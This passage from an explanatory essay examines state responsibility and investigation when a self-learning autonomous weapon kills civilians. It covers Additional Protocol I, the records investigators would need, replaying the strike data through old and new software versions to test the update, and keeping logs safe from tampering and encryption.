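State responsibility generally does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Investigators would have to show that the state broke a rule, such as the duty to take all feasible precautions, and the four deaths alone do not prove that. But if reviewers never tested how the software learns, a headquarters approved it for farmland, and nobody passed on an earlier warning, these failures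 together could amount to a breach, even if none of the people involved committed a crime.

On these facts, it is quite possible that nobody is criminally guilty and the state still owes compensation. Compensation would close part of Sparrow's gap, though not for anyone who thinks a particular person should bear the blame. But payment depends on the state accepting that it was at fault. The American military, for example, rejected the claim of Barakat, the farm worker wounded in Syria.

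### Records an investigator would need

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Did the update cause the strike? | Every version of the software, and the sensor data it used before the strike |
| What caused the update? | The pictures and labels the software learned from, with times |
| What did the commander know? | Her briefing, the test results she received and the limits she set |
| Could the operator have stopped it? | What her screen showed, and when commands left and arrived |
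| What did the developer know? | Test results, fault reports and internal messages |
| Did the state take feasible precautions? | Legal reviews, approvals, reports of earlier incidents and the other weapons available |

The most useful test is to run the sensor data from the strike through both versions of the software. If the old version scores the trailer at 0.35 and the new one scores it at 0.93, with everything else unchanged, the update caused the increase. If both score it above 0.9, the fault was already present at activation. Investigators could also repeat the update without the picture of the tank covered in tyres, to see whether that picture caused the increase.

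This works even if nobody can explain why the network treats a trailer as similar to a tank, a difficulty Hua expects to be common with weapons that learn. But the aircraft must save the old versions of the software. If each version takes up 100 megabytes, the old versions from 20 updates would fit on a two-gigabyte memory card. If the aircraft learn separately, investigators need the history of each one.

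Heller cites SIPRI researchers who list digital trails and logs among the features of autonomous weapons that could help an investigation. He finds it hard to imagine someone deliberately using such a weapon to commit a war crime without leaving a trace in the system. That is plausible for an order to attack civilians. The trailer case is harder, because the logs would record what the software calculated but not what the commander understood. Establishing whether she had read the warning about farm vehicles might depend on an email or a colleague's memory.

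The records must also survive and reach someone independent. If the enemy shoots down an aircraft, its log is lost unless the aircraft has already sent a copy, and jamming may prevent that. Since the army holds the surviving logs, it could delete or alter them. To guard against this, the army could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file soon after the mission, which would reveal later changes without disclosing military secrets.

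Encryption makes access even harder. Ukrainian investigators were able to examine the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone because its computer was unencrypted. An army has good reason to encrypt its weapons so that the enemy can't copy them, but investigators on the victims' side would then have to ask the attacking army for the key.
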